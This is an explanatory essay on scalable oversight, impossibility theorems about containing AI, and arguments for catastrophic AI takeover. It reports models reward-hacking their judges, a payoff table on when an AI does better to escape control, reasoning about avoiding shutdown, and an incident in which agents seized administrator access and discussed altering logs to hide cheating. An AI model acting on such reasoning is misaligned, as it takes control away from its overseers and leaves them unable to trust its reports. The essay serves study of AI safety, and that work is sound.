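The two studies probably disagree because the judges could check the claims in one but not in the other. A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. A judge who hears that supersonic airliners once carried passengers cannot check this within the debate, and can only decide which side sounds more plausible. Carro and colleagues also made one debater defend the false statement every time, so their disagreement revealed nothing. Critics in the other study could agree with the proposer, so it was informative when they disagreed.

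Two experiments from 2024 fit this explanation. As Elasky and colleagues summarise them, Akbir Khan's team found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, while Zachary Kenton's team found smaller gains when the judge could see everything. A hidden passage gives debaters facts the judge lacks, and quotations from it give the judge solid evidence. Assigning sides on the code problems and letting debaters choose their side on the science questions would show how much of the difference comes from the rules and how much from the subject.

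### What happens during training

Judging finished debates is easier than using the verdicts to train a model, because training gives the model many chances to discover what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of this kind of training with highly capable models. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training signal.

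Without debate, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while the share of problems it got right fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. In the debate version, one model played both the solver and a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked slightly higher than it had without debate and stayed at that level.

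| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is small, but the lack of a later decline is important because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate also gave the model a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless it includes some restriction of this kind. But the limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle flaw at length, and a more capable critic might find a weakness in the judge that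 nobody anticipated.

### Students that outdo their teachers

Weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't try to improve the judge. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, to see whether the student would end up better than its teacher. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

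share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, or 50%.

A student can surpass its teacher because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If a teacher mislabels 40% of yes-or-no questions at random, the right label is still the more common one for every type of question, and a student with enough examples can learn nearly all the right answers. But if the 40% are all the questions about law, the student learns the teacher's mistaken view of law. Irving and colleagues observed in 2018 that learning from labels can't go beyond the training data, except by removing unsystematic errors.

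People supervising a superintelligence would probably make systematic mistakes, because they misunderstand difficult subjects in similar ways. A much stronger system might be better at predicting those mistakes, and training would reward it for repeating them. Whether it would do so depends on whether the truth or the supervisors' version of it is easier to learn, which may vary by subject.

Kenton and colleagues used a variant of this measure for their debate experiment. Debate recovered 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points) between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers. Their starting point was the model trained with the judge alone. If the starting point is instead the weak judge's own score, 66.7% of problems solved, training with the judge alone recovers 56% of the gap and training with debate recovers 76%. Shares from different papers are therefore comparable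 only if they use the same starting point.

Researchers also need correct answers to calculate the ceiling, so they can use the measure to test methods on problems people have already solved, but not to confirm that a method works on problems that people can't solve.

### Oversight as an Elo contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap grows. They adapted Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of success is

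p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A 400-point disadvantage gives 1/11, or about 9%, and an 800-point disadvantage gives about 1%.

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent of oversight. Engels and colleagues plotted both against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expect each line to be flat at both ends, because a model below some level can't play the game at all, and above another level extra ability stops helping. In noughts and crosses, for example, a competent adult plays as well as a genius.

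They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and so on. Oversight must succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table shows a 400-point gap in a game where each point of general rating adds one point of skill on both sides.

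| Links in the chain | Success if the game favours neither side | Success if it gives the overseer a 400-point head start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

A chain of overseers makes oversight less likely to succeed when the overseer and the system are evenly matched at each link, because every link is another chance to fail. A chain helps only when the overseer already has the advantage, and even then too many links reduce the benefit.

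Engels and colleagues ran four games between language models and used the results to estimate how often the best chain would succeed across a 400-point gap.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group of six | 13.5% | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
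| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improved, opponents faster |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Overseers improved, opponents hardly did |

Debate has by far the highest success rate of the four games, but only because a judge that guesses is right half the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 100, debate would score about 3, the lowest of the four. As the capability gap grows, its success rate approaches 50%.

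The other differences come from how quickly each side improves and where it starts. In the debates, more capable models were better judges, but they didn't win more often as debaters because their opponents were trying equally hard. In the code game, extra ability helped the side writing flawed programs more than the side auditing them, which would make oversight harder with every generation. But much of that advantage came from ordinary programming skill, and the stronger models' flaws were no harder to detect.

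These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. They assume that the lines stay straight, that the links in a chain are independent, and that votes on Chatbot Arena measure general ability, when they partly measure taste. The models were also instructed to act against the overseer but not trained to do so. Still, the outcome depends heavily on the game, so developers should look for forms of oversight where the overseer starts ahead and gains more from extra ability.

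### Judges facing a much larger gap

Some checks work however much more capable the system is than its judge. Suppose that an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Doing this directly takes about a billion multiplications. A checker can instead multiply the second table by a random list of zeros and ones, multiply the first table by the result, and compare this with the claimed answer multiplied by the same list. This takes a few million steps, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time, whatever system produced it. If the checker repeats this five times with new random lists, a wrong answer passes every check at most 1 time in 32.

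Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend this idea to human checkers who make mistakes. They prove that a person can limit the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever strategy the AI system uses, if there are known limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

One of their examples is a conference schedule that must satisfy a long list of requirements. If 20% of the requirements fail, 14 random checks have a more than 95% chance of catching a failure. If only one of 100 fails, it takes about 300 random checks to reach that probability, so the organiser should check all 100 instead. Extra checks also make a flawless schedule more likely to be rejected if the checker sometimes makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reject a claim as soon as one check fails, so a person who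 carries out each check correctly 95% of the time would accept a flawless schedule only 49% of the time after 14 checks.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the prover's ability, but it does require knowing how often a check misses a false claim. That rate can be calculated for the tables, but nobody knows it for an economic plan or a legal strategy, where it could rise as the system gets better at writing plans that pass.

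Debate has a similar weakness at its last step. Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of the simple questions on which a debate might end. If disputes ended on random questions, the wrong side would win about 2% of the time. But a skilful debater can steer the dispute towards a question the judge gets wrong. If it has 100 possible endings to choose from, there is an 87% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one. An equally skilful opponent should resist the steering and try to correct the judge's mistake, though this may fail when the judge firmly believes something false. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start, and suggested using several judges, training them, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

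Experiments so far provide only hints about how these effects balance as the gap widens. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this. Carro and colleagues suggest tentatively that debate may work best at moderate gaps, since it did little for judges close to the debaters' level and harmed the weakest models. People don't fit this pattern well, because they improved even though they were probably further behind the debaters than many of the models were. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work which found that larger models are better critics, but that their own answers are harder to criticise. Critics may keep up if both change at the same rate, but debate will eventually stop helping if answers become harder to fault faster than critics improve.

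Researchers could look for that point by using the same task and debaters each time, training the debaters against progressively weaker judges, and measuring accuracy with each judge. A gradual decline would give some basis for predicting accuracy at larger gaps. If accuracy held steady and then collapsed, success with today's models would be poor evidence that the same method will work on much more capable ones.

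## Do impossibility theorems show that control must fail?

Impossibility theorems show that no single test can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. They don't show that people must lose control of advanced AI, because a test can still be right about particular programs, and engineers can design a system so that they can prove specific facts about what it will do.

Proof is attractive because it might avoid the problem of weak judges. If people can't judge a superintelligence by its answers, they could try to examine its program before running it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) argued that this can't work in general. The Max Planck Society announced the paper under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is much broader than the theorem supports.

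### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to 100 clearly finishes, but other cases are harder to judge. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that this search fits into a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, with only 25 states. If the machine never stops, watching it run won't settle the question, because however long we watch, we can't rule out that it will stop later.

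Alan Turing proved that no program can give the right answer for every program and input. Suppose somebody had written one, called Halts. They could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

1. Use Halts to find out whether P would finish if it received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, loop forever. If the answer is no, stop.

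When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if Halts outputs yes and stops if Halts outputs no. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no version of Halts can always be right.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether any other program will harm people. They take an arbitrary program T with an input I and build a program called HaltHarm:

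1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. If that finishes, do something that harms people.

HaltHarm does harm exactly when T finishes, so anyone who had Harm could use it to find out whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so Harm can't exist. If T were a search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, Harm would settle the conjecture.

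The proof is correct, but it concerns arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. No algorithm can do this in every case, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

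Their definition requires a containment strategy to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A strategy that blocked every harmful action and a few harmless ones would fail, although most people would call that containment. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), adds a concession that approximate methods might leave only an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". All of those errors could be false alarms without contradicting the theorem.

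The step from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence is also doubtful. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but its owner only has to consider the programs on it to predict what it will do. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues that developers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It adds that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

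The argument doesn't depend on intelligence. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca extends the conclusion to human-level AI, and asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. The theorem applies equally to spreadsheets. A spreadsheet with macros could run an arbitrary computation and then delete the payroll records, so no test can identify every spreadsheet that would do so, yet companies still use them. Alfonseca and colleagues say much the same about smartphone apps, but doubt that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice. They may well be right, but because of what a superintelligence could do rather than because of the halting problem.

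### Rice's theorem and alignment

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no test can determine for every program whether it will ever print the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is longer than 1,000 lines, which a test can determine because it depends only on the program's text.

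Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to alignment. They assume that the problem of stating what people want has already been solved by a judge function J(i, o), which returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 if not. A model is aligned if J returns 1 for every input. Some programs meet this condition and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no verifier can be right about every model.

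Their illustration is an adversarial model that works like Contrary. The model contains a copy of the verifier, which it runs on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives an unacceptable answer, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only acceptable ones.

Melo and colleagues are more hopeful than Alfonseca and colleagues because developers don't have to start with an arbitrary model. Developers can start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Melo and colleagues titled the later version of their paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

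### Safety by restricted design

A small checker shows how this avoids the theorems. Suppose it approves a program only if every loop repeats a number of times fixed before the loop begins, and no function calls itself. If it finds anything else in the program's text, such as a "repeat until" loop, it reports that it hasn't shown that the program finishes.

| Program | Does it finish? | Checker's report |
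| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the numbers from 1 to 100, using a loop that repeats 100 times | Yes | Finishes |
| Repeat one instruction forever | No | Not shown to finish |
| Start at 10 and repeat "subtract 1" until the result is 0 | Yes | Not shown to finish |
| Search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | Only if the conjecture is false | Not shown to finish |

The checker never approves a program that runs forever. It rejects HaltHarm, because running an arbitrary program requires an unbounded loop, but it also rejects the harmless countdown. A better checker could recognise that the countdown must reach 0, but Turing's result implies that any checker that never wrongly approves a program must still reject some programs that finish.

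A program that finishes isn't necessarily safe, but developers can guarantee other properties in a similar way. Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump, and a few lines of ordinary code reduce any dose above 2 units to 2 units. Developers can prove, without knowing how the AI works, that no single dose will exceed 2 units. The proof would hold even for a superintelligence, if it couldn't change the code or the pump. But because the developers specified only a limit on single doses, the patient could still die from fifty doses of 2 units or from getting no insulin at all.

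Tests can settle many cases if they are allowed to answer "unknown" in others. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of containment with busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that do the most before they stop. At the time, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with five states would ever stop. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled all 181,385,789 five-state machines they needed to consider, with a proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. They relied mostly on "deciders", programs that answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including one that behaves chaotically for more than 10^51 steps before it enters a loop.

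This work took an online collaboration about two years, although a five-state machine has only ten rules. Some six-state machines seem to involve hard open problems in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, the machine never stops, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. It can therefore be impossible, at least by standard methods, to prove whether even a single program stops.

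CSER argues that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is reasonable for code that people write, but less reassuring for trained models. A systematic search through small programs turned up the thirteen difficult five-state machines, which nobody had designed. Training is also a search, though a very different one, and its results can surprise the people who run it.

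### The broader claim of uncontrollability

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method. He observes that nobody has proved control possible even in principle, although safety researchers assume it is. He expects them to achieve "Safer AI" at best, not 100% safe AI, and considers this inadequate when a failure could end humanity.

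The argument is strongest when a system makes many decisions. If each of a million decisions carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. A test with a tiny error rate might therefore be inadequate for a system that acts constantly and can do irreversible harm.

Yampolskiy also argues that control and safety conflict. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four kinds of control:

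- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it waits until it can stop safely, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

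A car that follows every order will follow dangerous ones, while a car that overrides bad orders takes decisions away from the passenger. Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement gives people both control and safety.

These are serious arguments, but they don't prove that control must fail. Small risks add up to near-certainty only if they don't shrink quickly enough. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never reach 2%. A 1% chance of extinction is also much better than a 50% chance, though Yampolskiy denies that safety from existential risk can be partial. The conflict between control and safety is less sharp if the passenger can cancel the trip to the gym. People can delegate many decisions and keep a veto, though a veto doesn't help against harm they notice too late.

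*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists uncontrollability as proved only "under degenerate conditions". The proof concerns explicit control and relies on self-referential orders such as "disobey this order". Nobody can follow such an order, so the result applies equally to people, including a person who tries to control himself. The survey concludes that 100% guarantees of safety are unattainable but probabilistic ones are possible.

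*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (April 2026) makes a stronger claim. It argues from results by Gödel and Turing that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But if "expressive enough" means able to run any program, ordinary laptops also meet that condition, and most of what they do is predictable.

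| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| No program can tell, for every program, whether it will do harm | Proved |
| No program can tell, for every AI model, whether all its outputs are acceptable | Proved, given a fixed standard that some models meet and others don't |
| No system can obey every possible order literally | Proved, because some orders contradict themselves |
| Nobody can prove any AI system safe | False: Yampolskiy himself calls a fixed noughts-and-crosses program fully controllable and safe |
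| Nobody can reduce the risk from a superintelligence to an acceptable level | Argued, not proved |

### What remains hard for large neural networks

For a large neural network, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. One pass through the network takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always finishes. As Melo and colleagues point out, one could in principle try every input and check each output with the judge function. But if a prompt has 1,000 fragments, with 100,000 possibilities for each, there are 10^5000 possible prompts, and no computer could check more than a tiny fraction of them.

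An agent runs a model in a loop that could continue forever, but a counter outside the model can stop the loop after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a penalty for running that grows until it exceeds any possible reward. This safeguard is weaker because it works only if the trained system pursues the objective its developers gave it, which is part of what the developers need to verify. Even an agent that is certain to stop can do a lot of damage in a limited number of steps. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the agent aligned.

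Proofs about ordinary software usually rely on the way programmers divide it into parts with known jobs. A large neural network instead consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody assigns a job to each. A cautious checker might therefore report "not shown safe" for every large network, which would be correct but useless.

It is also hard to state what the proof should establish. A limit on insulin doses is easy to write down, but harm in general depends on how people and the rest of the world respond. Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification as a method of containment partly for this reason, since a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. Their other reason is that its developers would use a general-purpose programming language. This reason is weaker because people can write simple, verifiable programs in such languages.

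Capable AI could make some of this easier. Melo and colleagues support a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build systems from components with proven safety properties. An AI system might write ordinary software together with a proof that it meets stated requirements, and a small proof checker could verify the result however capable the AI was. People would run the verified software instead of relying on the network that wrote it. This could work well for a pump controller or a payment system, but it would be much less useful for negotiating a treaty, because nobody can list in advance everything that would make an agreement harmful.

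## Which catastrophic-risk arguments need superintelligence?

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is that a superintelligence would take control of the world from people. This argument depends on superintelligence mainly for its final step, the claim that the AI would succeed. The earlier steps, which explain why an AI system might seek power and why its developers might fail to prevent this, also apply to systems at or below human level.

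Bostrom made the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. An essay on the institute's website, MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), presents much the same case. The argument has five premises:

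1. People will build a superintelligence.
2. It will pursue goals.
3. Present methods will not make those goals safe.
4. Most goals give a system reason to gain power and to resist changes to itself.
5. Superior ability is enough for a superintelligence to prevail over people.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Reaching 90% through this argument requires great confidence in all five premises. If they are equally likely, each must be about 98% likely given the ones before it. At 80% each, the combined probability falls to 33%. AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways, so doubting a premise lowers only the estimated risk from this route.

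Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the philosophical literature, *Artificial Intelligence*, advises readers to treat catastrophic-risk arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not nearly certain.

### Will people build a superintelligence?

The first premise is about superintelligence by definition. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended it in stages: people will build human-level AI, which will lead to AI that surpasses most people, which will lead to AI that far surpasses them. He added the condition "absent defeaters", since a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could interrupt the process. The later stages also depend on whether AI research can sustain an intelligence explosion or something close to it, which remains uncertain.

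Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, rejects the whole discussion. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that it does harm when it dominates public debate. He has a point that the word is vague, but it can still describe something real. AI systems already outperform the best people in several fields, even though there is no agreed definition of superintelligence.

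A different objection is that people could decide not to build superintelligence. MIRI agrees that they could, and wrote its essay to persuade governments to stop. The first premise is therefore a forecast of what will happen if policy doesn't change. Bales and colleagues expect any refusal to build it to be local and temporary, because companies and armed forces have strong reasons to compete and no global body can enforce a permanent ban. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United States.

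### Would it pursue goals?

MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, but it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does.

MIRI argues that long, difficult tasks require this kind of persistence. A large engineering project keeps running into surprises, and a system that gives up or loses track of the aim won't finish it. Customers want AI that can finish such projects, so developers have good reason to build systems that pursue goals. Such persistence doesn't require superintelligence, since today's coding agents already try another approach when their first attempt fails.

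Eric Drexler, who studies future technologies, argued in 2019 that developers could and should build very advanced AI without goals of this sort. Such AI could consist of many separate services, each of which does a limited job and then stops. But even if Drexler is right that this is possible, many developers are building agents anyway. His argument supports a safer design, but it isn't much evidence that companies will choose it.

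A more theoretical argument is that any sufficiently advanced system will act as if it has goals. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to juice, tea to coffee and juice to tea, and will pay $1 to swap its drink for one it prefers. Someone could swap its juice for coffee, then the coffee for tea, then the tea for juice, leaving it with its original drink and $3 poorer. According to the argument, an advanced system would avoid such losses, so it would have consistent preferences and would choose whatever best satisfied them.

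Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have challenged this reasoning. An agent can avoid exploitation without maximising anything. The agent with circular tastes could remember its earlier swaps and refuse the last one. The argument also applies only to systems clever enough to notice they are being exploited, so the practical demand for agents is better evidence that AI will have goals.

### Would its goals be safe?

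Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that arbitrarily high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligence would not necessarily be wise enough to avoid harming people. A programmer could, for example, reverse the score that a chess program tries to maximise, and the program would then search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said something similar in Toronto in November 2026: "Being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things."

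Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the takeover argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Bostrom defends orthogonality for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the best means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think that only general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on and change one's goals, would make AI a threat to humanity.

| Sense of "intelligence" | Can it go with almost any goal? | Could it threaten humanity? |
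| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill at finding means to a given end | Perhaps | No |
| General intelligence, including reflection on goals | No, because the system would seek rational and ethical coherence | Yes |

The takeover argument needs a single sense of "intelligence" that gets a yes in both columns, and Müller and Cannon think there isn't one.

Both of Müller and Cannon's negative answers are open to doubt. Bales and colleagues point out that some people have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of intelligent agents. If general intelligence and dangerous goals can coexist in people, they might coexist in machines too. Reflection also needs a standard for judging goals, and a system that uses its present goal as the standard will tend to approve of that goal.

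It is also unclear why a system has to reflect on its goals to be dangerous. One that is excellent at hacking, persuasion and weapons design could do enormous harm even if it never thinks about ethics. Bales and colleagues therefore suggest "supercapability" as a better term than "superintelligence". The argument depends on skill at tasks that help a system gain power, and framing it this way avoids the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon identified.

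The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence. Even if this is true, it shows only that dangerous goals are possible, and developers might build only systems with harmless goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed in 2015 that safety depends on the goals future systems develop, and that these will reflect human intentions, training material and technical limits. An argument for catastrophic risk that relies on the thesis therefore also needs evidence about the goals that training produces.

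Much of that evidence comes from systems far below the human level. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which training goes wrong:

- Reward misspecification happens when developers reward the wrong thing. One system learned to play a boat-racing video game in which it earned points along the way. Instead of finishing the race, it steered in circles and collected points indefinitely.
- Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Another system learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and picked up shields for protection. It went on collecting shields in places with no monsters, where they were useless.

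MIRI compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but that didn't become people's goal. They developed a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar proxy goals, which would stop matching what developers want once the systems were clever enough to find new ways of achieving those goals.

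The comparison with evolution is useful but incomplete, because developers can look at what a system does, change its training and try again, while natural selection had no such foresight. MIRI concedes that training is much less random than evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more broadly that people design AI and can regulate it, and that a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but reply that good intentions may not be enough if developers can't foresee the misbehaviour, especially if a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous only after release.

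Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them (80,000 Hours, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Penalizing cheating sometimes trains a model to cheat more cleverly. His argument is a better answer to Goertzel than the orthogonality thesis is, because he names a particular goal that training tends to produce.

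None of this requires superintelligence, though greater ability would make the problem worse. Human feedback is a poor guide once people can't judge a system's work. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". It created a team to find better techniques and disbanded it ten months later.

### Would it seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few intermediate aims help achieve many different final goals. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or rent computers. Staying in operation would also help, because it couldn't prove theorems if people switched it off. It would also have reason to keep its present goal, because it might stop working on theorems if that goal changed.

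The same reasoning applies to goals such as curing a disease or winning at chess, but not to every goal. Bales and colleagues mention the goal of doing nothing, which money and influence would do little to advance. A goal that ends within hours also gives a system less reason to accumulate power than one that lasts for decades.

Researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. As a simple illustration, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying in operation leaves nine others available. If a system's goal ranks all ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome will be one of those nine in 90% of cases, so the system will usually have a reason to avoid shutdown.

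But the goals that training produces aren't random. Developers could reward a system for accepting shutdown, which might make shutdown the outcome it ranks highest. Preferring to stay in operation is also very different from wanting to rule the world.

Philosophers disagree about how far instrumental convergence extends. Dmitri Gallow concluded in 2023 that some of the proposed aims are plausibly convergent and others are not. Bales and colleagues note that his results against convergence assume that a system's desires are random, so they may not apply to trained systems. Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor.

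Even a system with a reason to seek power may do better to leave people in control. Suppose it would achieve its goal with probability c if it cooperated with people, and would escape their control with probability s if it tried. If a successful escape guarantees the goal and a failed one leads to permanent shutdown, trying to escape improves its chances only when s is greater than c.

| Situation | c | s | Better plan |
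| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak system that people let work as it likes | 90% | 5% | Cooperate |
| Much more capable system with the same goal and the same freedom | 90% | 95% | Escape |
| Weak system that people are about to replace | 2% | 5% | Escape |

A harmless system can thus become dangerous by becoming more capable, with no change in its goal. But a weak system can also have reason to resist if it has little to lose, so this premise doesn't strictly need superintelligence. The calculation assumes that the system plans carefully and cares only about its goal, which may not be true of trained models.

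Cohen (2026) argues in *The loss of control of AI* that systems trained to maximise long-term reward have an incentive to take complete control of that reward "if they can confidently do so", and that this means stopping people from interfering. His suggested remedies include myopia, which means training a system to care only about reward in the near future, and training it to imitate people. Each seems to make systems less capable, so a company that adopted them could fall behind its competitors. Cohen therefore thinks international coordination will be necessary.

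The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that systems below superintelligence sometimes seek control as a means to an end. According to Christiano's account, reported by the Romanian news site Digi24, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access, helped each other, set up a discussion forum and then discussed altering activity logs to hide their cheating from the human administrators. 80,000 Hours reports that the agents ended up controlling the computers running their own evaluation.

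Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, with two important differences: the agents did not treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Goertzel also doubts that they had any wider ambition. "These models are not evil. They're amoral," he told CNN (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). He thinks the agents didn't know they were cheating and were only trying to complete their goals.

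Goertzel's explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because the takeover argument doesn't assume malice. It requires only that a system pursue its goal and treat control as useful. But the incident doesn't show that such behaviour would keep growing. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) lists several ways in which a similar incident with a stronger model could end before a takeover. The model might stop seeking further control once it got its reward, or if it assessed going further as too risky. People might also notice while they could still reverse the damage.

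### Would it win?

This premise depends most on superintelligence. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world. MIRI compares it with the lead a modern army would have over an 11th-century army. The older army might have more soldiers and better commanders but would still lose.

MIRI explains how AI could gain such a lead by imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people and never rest. In one week they would do almost 200 years of thinking. MIRI considers this the minimum to expect from a superintelligence.

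Experiments would still slow AI scientists down. Suppose a new weapon takes people ten years to develop, including one year of building and testing. AI scientists would still need that year, so even if they did the rest of the work almost instantly, they would be only about ten times faster.

MIRI acknowledges this limit but replies that fast thinkers can plan around it. Engineers who design space probes can't afford many test flights, so they rely on careful planning and cheap simulations. A superintelligence could do the same for every project. It could also choose very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow much quicker experiments. These methods might cut the year of testing to weeks, but nobody knows how often they would work. Even ten times human speed could be a large advantage in a conflict.

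Stuart Russell, the author of a widely used AI textbook, compares the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may eventually make better moves than people. No human can beat the best chess programs, so he expects people to lose to such machines in the real world as well.

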